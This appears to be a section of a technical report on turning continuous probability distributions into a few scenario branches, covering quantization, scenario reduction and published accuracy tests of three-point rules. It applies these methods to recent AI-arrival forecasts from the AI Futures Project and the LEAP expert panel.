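Quadrature can leave the most likely dates far from any branch. Optimal quantization chooses the branch dates that minimize the average distance from the true date to the nearest one. The problem arose in the late 1940s in signal processing, where engineers had to represent a continuous signal with a limited number of levels. Siegfried Graf and Harald Luschgy's 2000 book is the standard mathematical treatment.

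The planner must first decide how to measure distance. Plain distance counts a branch that is 20 years off as ten times as bad as one that is 2 years off, and squared distance counts it as a hundred times as bad. An alternating procedure then finds the points:

1. Start with any three dates.
2. Assign every possible arrival date to the nearest of the three, which puts the boundaries halfway between neighbouring points.
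3. Move each point to the median of its cell for plain distance, or to the mean for squared distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the points stop moving, and give each point the probability of its cell.

No round can increase the average distance, so the procedure converges. The solution may be only locally best, so analysts try several starting points. The version that uses squared distance is called k-means clustering.

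Starting from the bracket medians of 1.58, 5 and 15.8 years, the plain version moves the points to 1.92, 5.71 and 16.5 years in the first round. It settles at 2.88, 9.38 and 24.7 years, with weights of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11, and the average distance to the assigned branch falls from 3.05 to 2.67 years. The squared version settles at 4.77, 21.0 and 66.4 years, with weights of 0.828, 0.156 and 0.015 (own calculations). Its tree has the right mean and 74 percent of the true variance. No three bracket means can keep more, because the average squared distance equals the variance lost within the brackets. But the tree puts every arrival in the next 12.9 years into a single branch.

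The average distance limits how wrong the tree can be. If a plan's value changes by at most $10 million for each year that arrival moves, the plain-distance tree gives an expected value within $27 million of the true one (2.67 × 10, own calculation). The average distance gives no such limit if the value jumps at a threshold date, or if it changes faster the longer arrival is delayed, as the monitoring office's cost does.

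Planners often cannot choose both dates and weights freely. Xu and Berger (2019), in *Best finite constrained approximations of one-dimensional probabilities*, derive the best approximation when either is fixed in advance. With fixed weights and plain distance, the best points are the bracket medians, which gives that method a justification beyond convenience. With fixed dates, the best weight for each is the total probability of the dates closest to it. If a team has already written stories set 2, 5 and 15 years from now, the boundaries are the midpoints, 3.5 and 10 years, and the example distribution gives the stories weights of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24 (own calculation).

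*Optimal Bregman quantization* (2025) extends the theory from squared distance to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared distance. Some of these measures penalize a miss in one direction more than an equal miss in the other, so a planner who thinks an unexpectedly early arrival is worse than an unexpectedly late one could use them.

### Reducing a large set of scenarios

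Discretization often starts from a long list of simulated cases, each with its own probability. This is usual in stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that looks for the best decision when some inputs are uncertain. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003) asked which cases to keep, and what probabilities to give them, so that the short list stays as close as possible to the long one. They proved that the whole probability of each deleted case should be added to that of the nearest remaining case.

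Two shortcuts help with the harder step of choosing which cases to delete. Backward reduction repeatedly deletes the case with the smallest product of weight and distance to its nearest neighbour. Forward selection starts with the best single case and keeps adding the one that helps most. Suppose a simulation gives five equally likely waits of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 years, and the planner wants three. Backward reduction can first delete the 2 (tied with the 3), which raises the weight of the 3 to 0.4. The 5 then has the smallest product, 0.2 × 2, so it is deleted next and its weight also goes to the 3. The result is 3, 9 and 20 years with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (own calculation).

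Dupačová and colleagues tested both shortcuts on a week of electricity demand for a German-style mix of thermal and pumped-storage plants, represented by 729 scenarios. They measured each reduced set's distance from the full set as a percentage of the best single scenario's distance. Deleting half the scenarios left a distance of about 10 percent, keeping ten left about 50 percent, and keeping three left 64 to 69 percent, depending on the algorithm. A single arrival date is easier to represent than 168 hours of demand. For the example distribution, the best single branch is on average 5.63 years from the true date. With the best three branches, the nearest one is on average 2.67 years away, or 47 percent of the single-branch distance (own calculation).

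*Scenario Reduction Revisited* (Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues, 2017) compares choosing points from the existing cases with placing new points freely. Free placement always gives a result at least as close to the original distribution, but restricting the choice to existing cases can at most double the distance, or multiply it by √2 if distance is measured as the root of the average squared distance. The paper also shows that the standard shortcut from the 2003 work is not guaranteed to come within any fixed multiple of the best answer. When each case is only a date, a computer can find the exact optimum quickly, because each cell is an unbroken stretch of the sorted list. The problem becomes difficult when each case has several dimensions.

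For AI scenarios, the restriction to existing cases has an advantage. Each run of a timelines model produces more than an arrival date, and may include the growth of computing power and the speed of research. A planner who keeps an actual run gets a complete and consistent history to write from, while an average of many runs may describe a path that the model would never produce. The distance between runs must then cover all these quantities, and somebody has to decide how many years of delay count as much as, say, a doubling of computing power. Henrion and Römisch, in *Problem-based optimal scenario generation and reduction in stochastic programming*, suggest replacing such general distances with measures built from the decision problem.

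### Years or the logarithm of years

Some of these methods give different branches if the planner works with the logarithm of the years until arrival. Bracket medians and the fixed three-point rules give the same branches because they use quantiles, and any increasing function, including the logarithm, maps each quantile to the matching quantile of the transformed distribution.

Bracket means change on a log scale, because averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the dates differ. For example, two dates of 10 and 40 years have an ordinary mean of 25 and a geometric mean of 20. Quadrature and optimal quantization change even more. The table gives the branches for the example distribution on each scale, with the log-scale branches converted back to years (own calculations; weights rounded).

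| Method | Scale | Branch dates (years) | Weights | Error in mean | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket median | Either | 1.58, 5, 15.8 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | −17% | −75% |
| Bracket mean | Years | 1.55, 5.36, 20.7 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0% | −54% |
| Bracket mean | Logarithm | 1.40, 5, 17.8 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | −11% | −67% |
| Gaussian quadrature | Years | 6.09, 60.9, 610 | 0.961, 0.039, 0.00001 | 0% | 0% |
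| Gaussian quadrature | Logarithm | 0.88, 5, 28.3 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 | −1% | −29% |
| Quantization, squared distance | Years | 4.77, 21.0, 66.4 | 0.828, 0.156, 0.015 | 0% | −26% |
| Quantization, squared distance | Logarithm | 1.47, 5, 17.0 | 0.27, 0.46, 0.27 | −12% | −68% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap between one year and two counts as much as the gap between 20 and 40. Every method then produces an early, a middle and a late branch that a planner could recognize as scenarios, though the mean and variance are less accurate. On the scale of years, the far tail dominates, and two of the methods produce no early branch. The logarithmic scale is better for a planner who would act very differently with one year's notice than with three, but much the same with 41 years as with 43. Switching from years to months, or from years until arrival to calendar dates, makes no difference to any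 of the methods.

Bickel and colleagues recommend working with logarithms whenever the quantity is lognormal, and say that even Swanson's rule then becomes almost perfectly accurate. This holds when the analyst applies the rule to the logarithm and puts the resulting mean and variance into the formulas for the lognormal's mean and variance. For the example distribution, this gives a mean of 8.18 years and a variance of 112, against true values of 8.24 and 117 (own calculation). But the branches are still at 1.39, 5 and 18.0 years, and a tree built from them understates the variance by 60 percent.

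## How accurate the methods are in published tests

Researchers test a discretization method on a distribution with a known mean and variance. They read off the quantiles, build the branches, and compare the tree's mean and variance with the true ones. Four studies published between 1983 and 2013 supply most of the evidence. All four assume the quantiles are exact, so they measure only the error the method adds. Apart from one oil prospect, the test distributions don't describe any particular quantity. The results still apply to arrival dates because the errors depend on the distribution's shape.

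### Bell-shaped distributions

Keefer and Bodily tested the methods on 78 beta distributions. A beta distribution lies between two fixed limits, and two parameters control how lopsided and how peaked it is. They paired parameter values from a set of twelve, ranging from 2 to 60, and every distribution had a single hump.

| Method | Mean: average error | Mean: worst error | Variance: average error | Variance: worst error |
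|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.46% | 1.6% |
| Swanson's rule | 0.05% | 0.33% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Bracket median, five equal brackets | 0.75% | 3.4% | 21.5% | 30.2% |
| PERT formulas | 42% | 451% | 549% | 5,506% |

The PERT formulas do badly because they rely on the highest possible value, which may be extremely unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100 years, the most lopsided of the 78 distributions has a mode of 1.7 years and a mean of 3.2, but PERT estimates the mean as (0 + 4 × 1.7 + 100) / 6, or 17.8 years (own calculation). A planner who asks experts for the earliest, most likely and latest conceivable arrival dates would have the same problem.

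Extended Pearson-Tukey remained the most accurate method when Keefer and Bodily combined two quantities, as a timelines model does when it adds the durations of two steps. Across 216 joint distributions of two dependent quantities, the average error in the variance of the sum was 0.4 percent for extended Pearson-Tukey, 2.8 percent for Swanson's rule and 22 percent for the bracket medians.

The ranking reverses if the planner cares about the chance of arrival by each date. The largest gap between the tree's cumulative distribution and the true one is 31.5 percentage points for extended Pearson-Tukey and 10 for the five bracket medians. Part of that difference comes from having two more branches, but the equal-thirds method, which has three branches like extended Pearson-Tukey, has a gap of 16.7 points (own calculation). Woodruff (2020), in *Discretization in decision analysis*, judges methods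 by the distance between the two cumulative distributions instead of by moments.

### Certainty equivalents

The mean is the right summary of a gamble only for someone indifferent to risk. For anyone else, decision analysts use the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that the person would consider as good as the gamble. A cautious company might accept a guaranteed $40 million instead of an even chance of $100 million or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 million on average.

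Keefer (1994), in *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations*, tested all six fixed three-point rules on this measure. The test set had 169 beta distributions, including the earlier 78, and four lognormals. Some of the new betas were J-shaped, with the density highest at one limit and falling away from it. According to Hammond and Bickel, extended Pearson-Tukey had the lowest error at several levels of risk aversion, including zero. Keefer found several of the rules quite accurate, as long as neither the risk aversion nor the distribution was too extreme.

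Keefer's study also responded to a surprising result from other research, which had found three-point sets that match several moments exactly but give poor certainty equivalents. The example distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose a company holds a licence that pays $1 million a year until AI arrives. In a common model of risk aversion,

certainty equivalent = −R × ln(average of exp(−payoff / R))

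where R is the company's risk tolerance, which is smaller for more cautious companies. With R at $10 million, the results are as follows (own calculations):

| Method | Certainty equivalent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | $5.77 million | |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | $5.73 million | −1% |
| Swanson's rule | $5.92 million | +3% |
| 25-50-25 | $5.76 million | 0% |
| Gaussian quadrature (in years) | $6.49 million | +12% |

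Quadrature is the least accurate of the four methods, even though it matches the first five moments. A cautious company's certainty equivalent depends mainly on the bad outcomes, which here are the early dates, and quadrature's earliest branch is 6.1 years away. The 25-50-25 result is nearly perfect only because its errors happen to cancel at this level of caution.

### About 2,800 shapes

These two studies mostly used beta distributions with little skew. Hammond and Bickel wanted a much wider range, so they used Karl Pearson's system of curves, in which the kurtosis and the square of the skewness determine the shape. *Kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the difference from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal curve and rises as the tails get thicker. Hammond and Bickel sampled the possible combinations of the two numbers in steps of 0.1, which gave about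 2,800 distributions, and scaled each to a mean and standard deviation of 1 so that the errors were comparable.

The table shows the typical error in the variance for five kinds of shape. We calculated it as the square root of the average squared error that Hammond and Bickel report, so that overestimates and underestimates do not cancel.

| Method | Bell-shaped, two limits | J-shaped | Early limit, long late tail | Tails on both sides | U-shaped |
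|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 1.5% | 14% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 32% |
| Zaino-D'Errico, second rule | 2.1% | 16% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Swanson's rule | 9.3% | 12% | 17% | 18% | 36% |
| 25-50-25 | 21% | 21% | 30% | 31% | 24% |
| Bracket mean (25, 50, 25) | 22% | 25% | 27% | 26% | 22% |
| Equal-thirds method | 41% | 48% | 50% | 51% | 42% |

The third column is the closest to an arrival forecast, which has an earliest possible date but no latest one. In that column, the second Zaino-D'Errico rule was the most accurate on the variance, while extended Pearson-Tukey was slightly better on the mean. Extended Pearson-Tukey also did best for bell-shaped distributions. For J-shaped distributions, it was the most accurate of the table's four fixed rules on the mean, and Swanson's rule was the most accurate on the variance. The differences between the top two were seldom large, and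 Hammond and Bickel recommend extended Pearson-Tukey for general use. The other two rules appear in *Online Supplement for Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2012). For distributions with a long late tail, the Miller-Rice rule understated the variance by 18.5 percent on average and the equal-weight Zaino-D'Errico rule by 16.6 percent, about as much as Swanson's rule.

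Bracket medians performed poorly throughout the tests. The equal-thirds method usually understated the variance by 40 to 50 percent, and when the distribution had a long late tail, the method's mean was too early by 9 percent of a standard deviation. Five bracket medians were better but still slightly worse than 25-50-25. Hammond and Bickel advise against bracket medians for anyone who wants to preserve moments. Bracket means match the distribution's mean by construction, but their variance error is more than a fifth and about the same for every shape.

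No fixed rule performed well on even a quarter of the U-shaped distributions, which have most of their probability near the two ends. Swanson's rule overstated their variance by up to 80 percent. An arrival forecast might have this shape if the forecaster thinks current AI methods will either succeed soon or fail and leave a long wait.

If arrival is certain within 40 years and its density is a symmetric U (a beta distribution with both parameters at one half), the chance of arrival between years 10 and 30 is only 33 percent. Extended Pearson-Tukey nevertheless puts 63 percent of the weight on a single branch at year 20 (own calculation). In such cases, Hammond and Bickel suggest a method that follows the actual curve, such as bracket means. Using five brackets instead of three cuts the typical variance error of bracket means on these shapes from 22 to 11 percent (own calculation from the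 published squared errors).

Hammond and Bickel also searched for the quantiles and weights that minimize the error in the mean for each kind of shape. For bell-shaped distributions, the best rule was nearly identical to extended Pearson-Tukey, with weights that differ by at most 0.002. For distributions with a long late tail, the best rule puts weights of 0.164, 0.672 and 0.164 on P4, P50 and P96. On the example distribution, this gives a mean of 8.22 years, against a true 8.24, and a variance 27 percent too low, slightly better than any of the six older rules (own calculation). Placing the outer points at unequal distances from the median barely improved the results for either shape.

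An earlier study, *The robustness of mean and variance approximations in risk analysis* (Johnson, 1998), reached nearly the same points. It compared formulas on beta, gamma, lognormal and F distributions, all bell-shaped with a longer upper tail. A weighted average of P4, P50 and P96 estimated the mean well across all four families. When used as three branches, the same points and weights also gave a reasonably accurate variance.

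### Where the tested region ends

The grid stopped at a squared skewness of 4 and a kurtosis of 10. A lognormal crosses the kurtosis limit at a log-spread of 0.53 and the skewness limit at 0.55 (own calculation). At 0.53, P90 is about twice as far away as the median, so the published accuracy figures cover a forecast with a median of 5 years only if its P90 is within about 10 years. Hammond and Bickel found that extending both limits by half did not change their conclusions, but the extended limits cover a lognormal only up to a log-spread of 0.63. The example distribution is well outside them, with a squared skewness of 38 and a kurtosis of 114. So is Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which has a median of 4 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 25.

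The most useful published figures beyond that boundary are 40 years old. Besides testing 78 beta distributions, Keefer and Bodily tested two rules on lognormal distributions with log-spreads from 0.1 to 1.5.

| Log-spread | Extended Pearson-Tukey: mean | Extended Pearson-Tukey: variance | Swanson's rule: mean | Swanson's rule: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0% | −1.7% | −0.1% | −8.3% |
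| 0.5 | −0.1% | −6.3% | −0.5% | −19.7% |
| 0.7 | −0.3% | −15.0% | −1.5% | −34.9% |
| 1.0 | −1.5% | −36.6% | −5.1% | −60.0% |
| 1.5 | −8.2% | −77.2% | −19.0% | −89.8% |

Inside the tested region, both rules match the mean almost exactly, and extended Pearson-Tukey also approximates the variance well. At a log-spread of 1, its mean is still good, but it understates the variance by more than a third, and at 1.5 by more than three quarters. The 0.46 percent average from the 78 betas is weak evidence about such cases. The most skewed of those betas has a skewness of 1.3, the same as a lognormal with a log-spread of 0.4 (own calculation).

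### Valuing an oil prospect

Bickel and colleagues carried out the most detailed test at a log-spread of 1. In it, a company is considering whether to buy an oil prospect whose reserves follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 90 million barrels of oil equivalent and a standard deviation of 118 million. This distribution has the same shape as the example distribution but a different scale, so the results apply directly to the example.

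The test used three value functions. In the linear function, every barrel is worth $5. In the concave function, each additional barrel is worth less than the one before, perhaps because the host government takes a larger share of larger fields. In the convex function, each additional barrel is worth more, as might happen when a project has large fixed costs. Bickel and colleagues compared each tree with 100,000 simulation runs. The table gives each tree's errors in the mean and variance of the value.

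| Method | Mean: concave | Mean: straight | Mean: convex | Variance: concave | Variance: straight | Variance: convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 0% | −1% | −4% | −18% | −36% | −72% |
| Zaino-D'Errico, second rule | 0% | −1% | −3% | −11% | −30% | −69% |
| Swanson's rule | −3% | −5% | −9% | −45% | −60% | −83% |
| 25-50-25 | −8% | −11% | −15% | −53% | −66% | −86% |
| Bracket median, three points | −14% | −17% | −21% | −66% | −75% | −90% |
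| Bracket mean, three points | +2% | 0% | −4% | −38% | −54% | −80% |
| Bracket mean, four points | +1% | 0% | −2% | −21% | −37% | −71% |
| Four-point lognormal set | −1% | 0% | 0% | +30% | 0% | −57% |

The prospect is worth $450 million on average with a linear value function. Swanson's rule underestimates this by about $23 million, 25-50-25 by $49 million and the three bracket medians by $76 million (own calculation). Bickel and colleagues point out that errors of this size could lose a company a competitive bid. Understating the variance is also dangerous in an auction, because the best bid depends on how uncertain the company is, and a company that thinks it knows the reserves well is more likely to overpay.

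Every method in the table estimates the variance less accurately when the value function is convex, because the late tail then matters more. The four-point lognormal set, built to match the mean and variance of the reserves, reproduces both exactly when the value is proportional to the reserves. Its variance is 30 percent too high under the concave function and 57 percent too low under the convex one. Matching the mean and variance of the arrival date would likewise not guarantee the right variance for a quantity that depends on the date.

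The function in this test is also only mildly convex. At the same log-spread, extended Pearson-Tukey underestimated the monitoring office's staff-years by 24 percent, compared with 4 percent in this test.

### How many simulation runs a rule is worth

Bickel and colleagues then asked how many random runs a simulation would need to beat each rule. Their standard is a 95 percent chance of being closer to the truth. The average of S runs has a standard error of σ / √S, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth 95 percent of the time. Setting that distance equal to the rule's error gives

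S = (1.96 × σ / error)²

For a lognormal with a log-spread of 1, the standard deviation σ is 131 percent of the mean. Swanson's rule has an error of 5.14 percent, so S = (1.96 × 131 / 5.14)², or about 2,500. The published figures include a correction for skew, which matters more for the average square than for the mean.

| Rule | Runs needed for the mean | Runs needed for the average square |
|---|---|---|
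| Zaino-D'Errico, second rule | 161,943 | 4,583 |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 29,499 | 2,781 |
| Zaino-D'Errico, equal weights | 2,722 | 895 |
| Swanson's rule | 2,495 | 941 |
| Miller-Rice one-step | 1,702 | 988 |
| 25-50-25 | 560 | 676 |

Three well-chosen branches can estimate the mean more accurately than tens of thousands of random draws. However, the 95 percent standard makes the rules look better than a less strict one would. A simulation needs only about an eighth as many runs to have an even chance of being more accurate than the rules, or roughly 300 for Swanson's rule and 3,500 for extended Pearson-Tukey (own calculation).

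A high run count can also mean that the quantity is hard to simulate. For the average cube, Swanson's rule is as accurate as a simulation with 34,475 runs, even though its estimate is 84 percent too low (own calculation). Most of the average cube comes from very rare late dates, which a simulation of ordinary size may miss altogether.

Bickel and colleagues limited the comparison to a single uncertain quantity with no later decisions. When a planner will learn something and then choose again, a simulation may need a second set of draws for each draw in the first, so 1,000 draws at each stage become a million. Trees avoid these nested draws, but their accuracy is then less predictable. *Value of information and the accuracy of discrete approximations*, a thesis on decisions about whether to buy information, reports that the usual accuracy patterns no longer hold when a decision comes between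 two discretized uncertainties.

### The dispute over Swanson's rule

Based on these results, Bickel and colleagues call it "an unacceptable professional practice" to estimate a lognormal quantity's moments by applying Swanson's rule to it directly. They would also exclude 25-50-25 and the equal-weight Zaino-D'Errico rule from any final analysis.

The rule's defenders in the oil industry had relied mainly on the mean. In a 2001 textbook, Rose defended cutting off the extremes before applying the rule, arguing that reserves in the top 1 percent of a lognormal occur far less often than the curve implies. Bickel and colleagues checked Rose's own example and found the mean only 1.5 percent too low, but the variance 59 percent too low. In a second truncated lognormal, with a skewness of 4.9 instead of 3.9, the mean was 10 percent too low and the variance 77 percent. Even with the extremes cut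 off, the rule's accuracy for the mean therefore depends on the example, and it greatly understates the variance in both.

Some analysts told Bickel and colleagues that 25-50-25 suits symmetric distributions and 30-40-30 (Swanson's rule) suits skewed ones. Bickel and colleagues replied that neither rule can be expected to preserve the mean of a skewed distribution, since both give the two tails equal weight. The advice has a little truth for skewed distributions, because Swanson's heavier outer weights bring the mean closer when the late tail is long. For symmetric distributions, it fails on a normal curve, where Swanson's rule is more accurate. It holds for a flat distribution, where 25-50-25 keeps 96 percent of the variance and Swanson's rule overshoots to 115 percent (own calculation).

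Two years later, Hammond and Bickel fixed the points at P10, P50 and P90 and looked for the weights that gave the smallest error in the mean. They found weights of 0.296, 0.408 and 0.296 for bell-shaped distributions with two limits, and 0.308, 0.384 and 0.308 for those with a long late tail. Within the tested region, Swanson's weights are therefore close to the best for estimating the mean from those three points. The example distribution needs outer weights of 0.345 to match its mean (own calculation), and no weights on those points can match its variance.

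### Later tests

Hammond and Bickel studied the same three quantiles in a second 2013 paper, *Approximating Continuous Probability Distributions Using the 10th, 50th, and 90th Percentiles*. They used the Johnson system of distributions, which includes the lognormal, and compared skewness and kurtosis as well as the mean and variance. They showed that the existing rules for weighting these points lie on a continuum, with each weighting suited to different conditions.

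Hammond and Bickel's next study, *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error*, dropped the assumption that quantiles are assessed perfectly. They took a range of beta distributions, allowed for errors around P10, P50 and P90, and worked out which true distributions were compatible with the assessed values. They then compared the resulting uncertainty about the moments with the differences between methods. According to UT Austin's summary, the choice of method usually made little difference to the mean, because the assessment errors were larger, but it mattered for the variance and higher moments even when those errors were large. The summary lists lognormals among the subjects for future work.

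Few tests cover heavier tails. Cook (2022), in *Swanson's rule of thumb*, tested Swanson's formula for the mean on three families of distributions. It worked well for gamma distributions, whose skewness is usually small, but for lognormal distributions its accuracy depended on the skewness being small. Pareto distributions can have tails so heavy that the skewness is infinite, and the formula worked for them only when the tail parameter was large, which makes the tail thin. Cook notes that people often choose a Pareto distribution because they expect a heavy tail.

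## What current AI arrival forecasts look like

The published tests cover distributions with at most a moderate late tail, but several current forecasts of AI arrival have much longer ones. Some assign some probability to no arrival at all. The forecasts also differ in which event they date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, from the first AI system with a given capability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A planner should therefore write the milestone and any conditions next to every date.

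### Three forecasts for automated coding

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives their dates and the wait until each one from mid-August 2026, when the post appeared. The last two columns compare the waits (own calculations).

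| Forecaster | P10 | P50 | P90 | P50 wait ÷ P10 wait | P90 wait ÷ P50 wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 (5 months) | November 2027 (15 months) | April 2030 (3.7 years) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | January 2027 (5 months) | January 2029 (29 months) | January 2050 (23 years) | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | June 2027 (10 months) | January 2030 (41 months) | October 2070 (44 years) | 4.1 | 12.9 |

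The two ratios are equal in a lognormal distribution, and both are 3.6 in the example distribution. Kokotajlo's forecast is therefore roughly lognormal and slightly narrower than the example. The other two forecasts have late tails that are long even on a logarithmic scale.

The three forecasters nearly agree about early arrival. Their P10 dates span five months, their medians just over two years, and their P90 dates four decades. Halstead and Kokotajlo have the same P10. If each forecaster built a tree with Swanson's rule, the early branches would be almost the same, but the late ones would be set in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

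A simple model in the same post helps explain the late dates. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an arrival date of May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, the date would be June 2029. For arrival to be as late as 2070, Lifland's P90, each doubling would have to take more than ten years (own calculations).

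The late tail comes mostly from doubt about whether the trend will continue and whether the model is right, which each forecaster adds by judgement. Ordinary uncertainty about the speed of the trend cannot produce dates that late. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's version of the group's full model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. These cuts of about ten percentage points moved P90 from shortly after January 2035 to January 2050 (own calculation).

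Lifland also made his forecast later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The group's previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he had chosen 2030 instead. In August he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's because three different methods had given him similar dates. He also made it a month earlier, because events seemed to be moving at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

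### The November revision

These forecasts soon changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

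The group also switched milestones. The November update mainly forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones. Its dates therefore can't be compared directly with the August quantiles for an Automated Coder. But Kokotajlo had also forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in August, giving it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027, so his median had moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

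Assuming that an AI able to replace a company's researchers could also replace its programmers, Lifland's median must have moved at least two years earlier, because his August median for replacing the programmers was January 2030 (own calculation). The dates had been moving earlier all year. In the spring, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

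For one of the methods behind the November dates, the group kept only the existing simulated runs of its model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among those runs was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a lower estimate for May gave a later date, because progress accelerated more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of the first set. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

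This kind of filtering leaves few runs for a late branch. If 4 percent of 10,000 runs survive, 400 remain, and only 40 of those lie beyond P90 (own calculation). A planner who wants to base a late scenario on an actual run, as the scenario-reduction methods allow, would have to choose from these 40, all of which come from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up.

The authors' probabilities that AI would reach the broader top-expert threshold before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for the broader milestone often argue that AI will still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect, and METR's report has no bearing on that argument. The objection matters for scenario branches because a planner might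 otherwise make every milestone's date earlier by the same amount. The new evidence could shorten the wait for the research milestone but leave a long gap between it and the broader one.

Mowshowitz also thinks the group has gone slightly too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

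### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Mowshowitz's proviso also applies to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The dates in the August post hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and those in the November update assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August, the group's supplementary notes implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none, so comparisons with its older dates are slightly uncertain.

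How much the condition matters depends on the slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced or proposed. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the broader milestone by three and a half to five months. These delays are small compared with the spread of the forecasts.

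An international agreement to slow down for many years, which Lifland favours, would have a much larger effect. Suppose a planner accepts Kokotajlo's August forecast but sees a 20 percent chance of an agreement that delays arrival by ten years. The chance of arrival by any date is then 80 percent of the original chance for that date plus 20 percent of the original chance for the date ten years earlier. With a lognormal curve fitted to Kokotajlo's three dates, the median moves only from November 2027 to April 2028, while P90 moves from April 2030 to December 2037 (own calculation). If the planner can influence the slowdown, it should be a separate choice or chance event in the tree, with separate arrival dates for each outcome.

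### A panel that gives some chance of no arrival

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does.

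AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

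The years are conditional on arrival before 2100, so a planner has to multiply them by the chance of that arrival (own calculation):

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, 2050 is the panel's P40, not its median. The overall median falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those dates. P90 has no date because 20 percent of the probability lies after 2100 or on AGI never arriving, and the question does not separate the two. Applying any of the three-point rules requires an assumption about that 20 percent.

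The multiplication also treats the medians as if they came from one person, and they may not. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The median answers to the two questions are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. Nobody in the group gives an overall chance close to that, and the median of their overall chances is 20 percent (own calculation). A planner who has the individual answers can multiply each member's two answers first and then take the median. Without them, the four overall figures are a reasonable approximation of the panel's view, but they may not match the distribution that any member holds.

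The panel's dates are far later than the AI Futures Project's, and differences in definition explain only part of the gap. The LEAP question sets a lower skill threshold than top-expert performance, but it adds a cost limit and requires a majority of panelists to agree, which might take years. It also has no condition about slowdowns. Even so, a 20 percent chance by 2039 is hard to reconcile with a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028.

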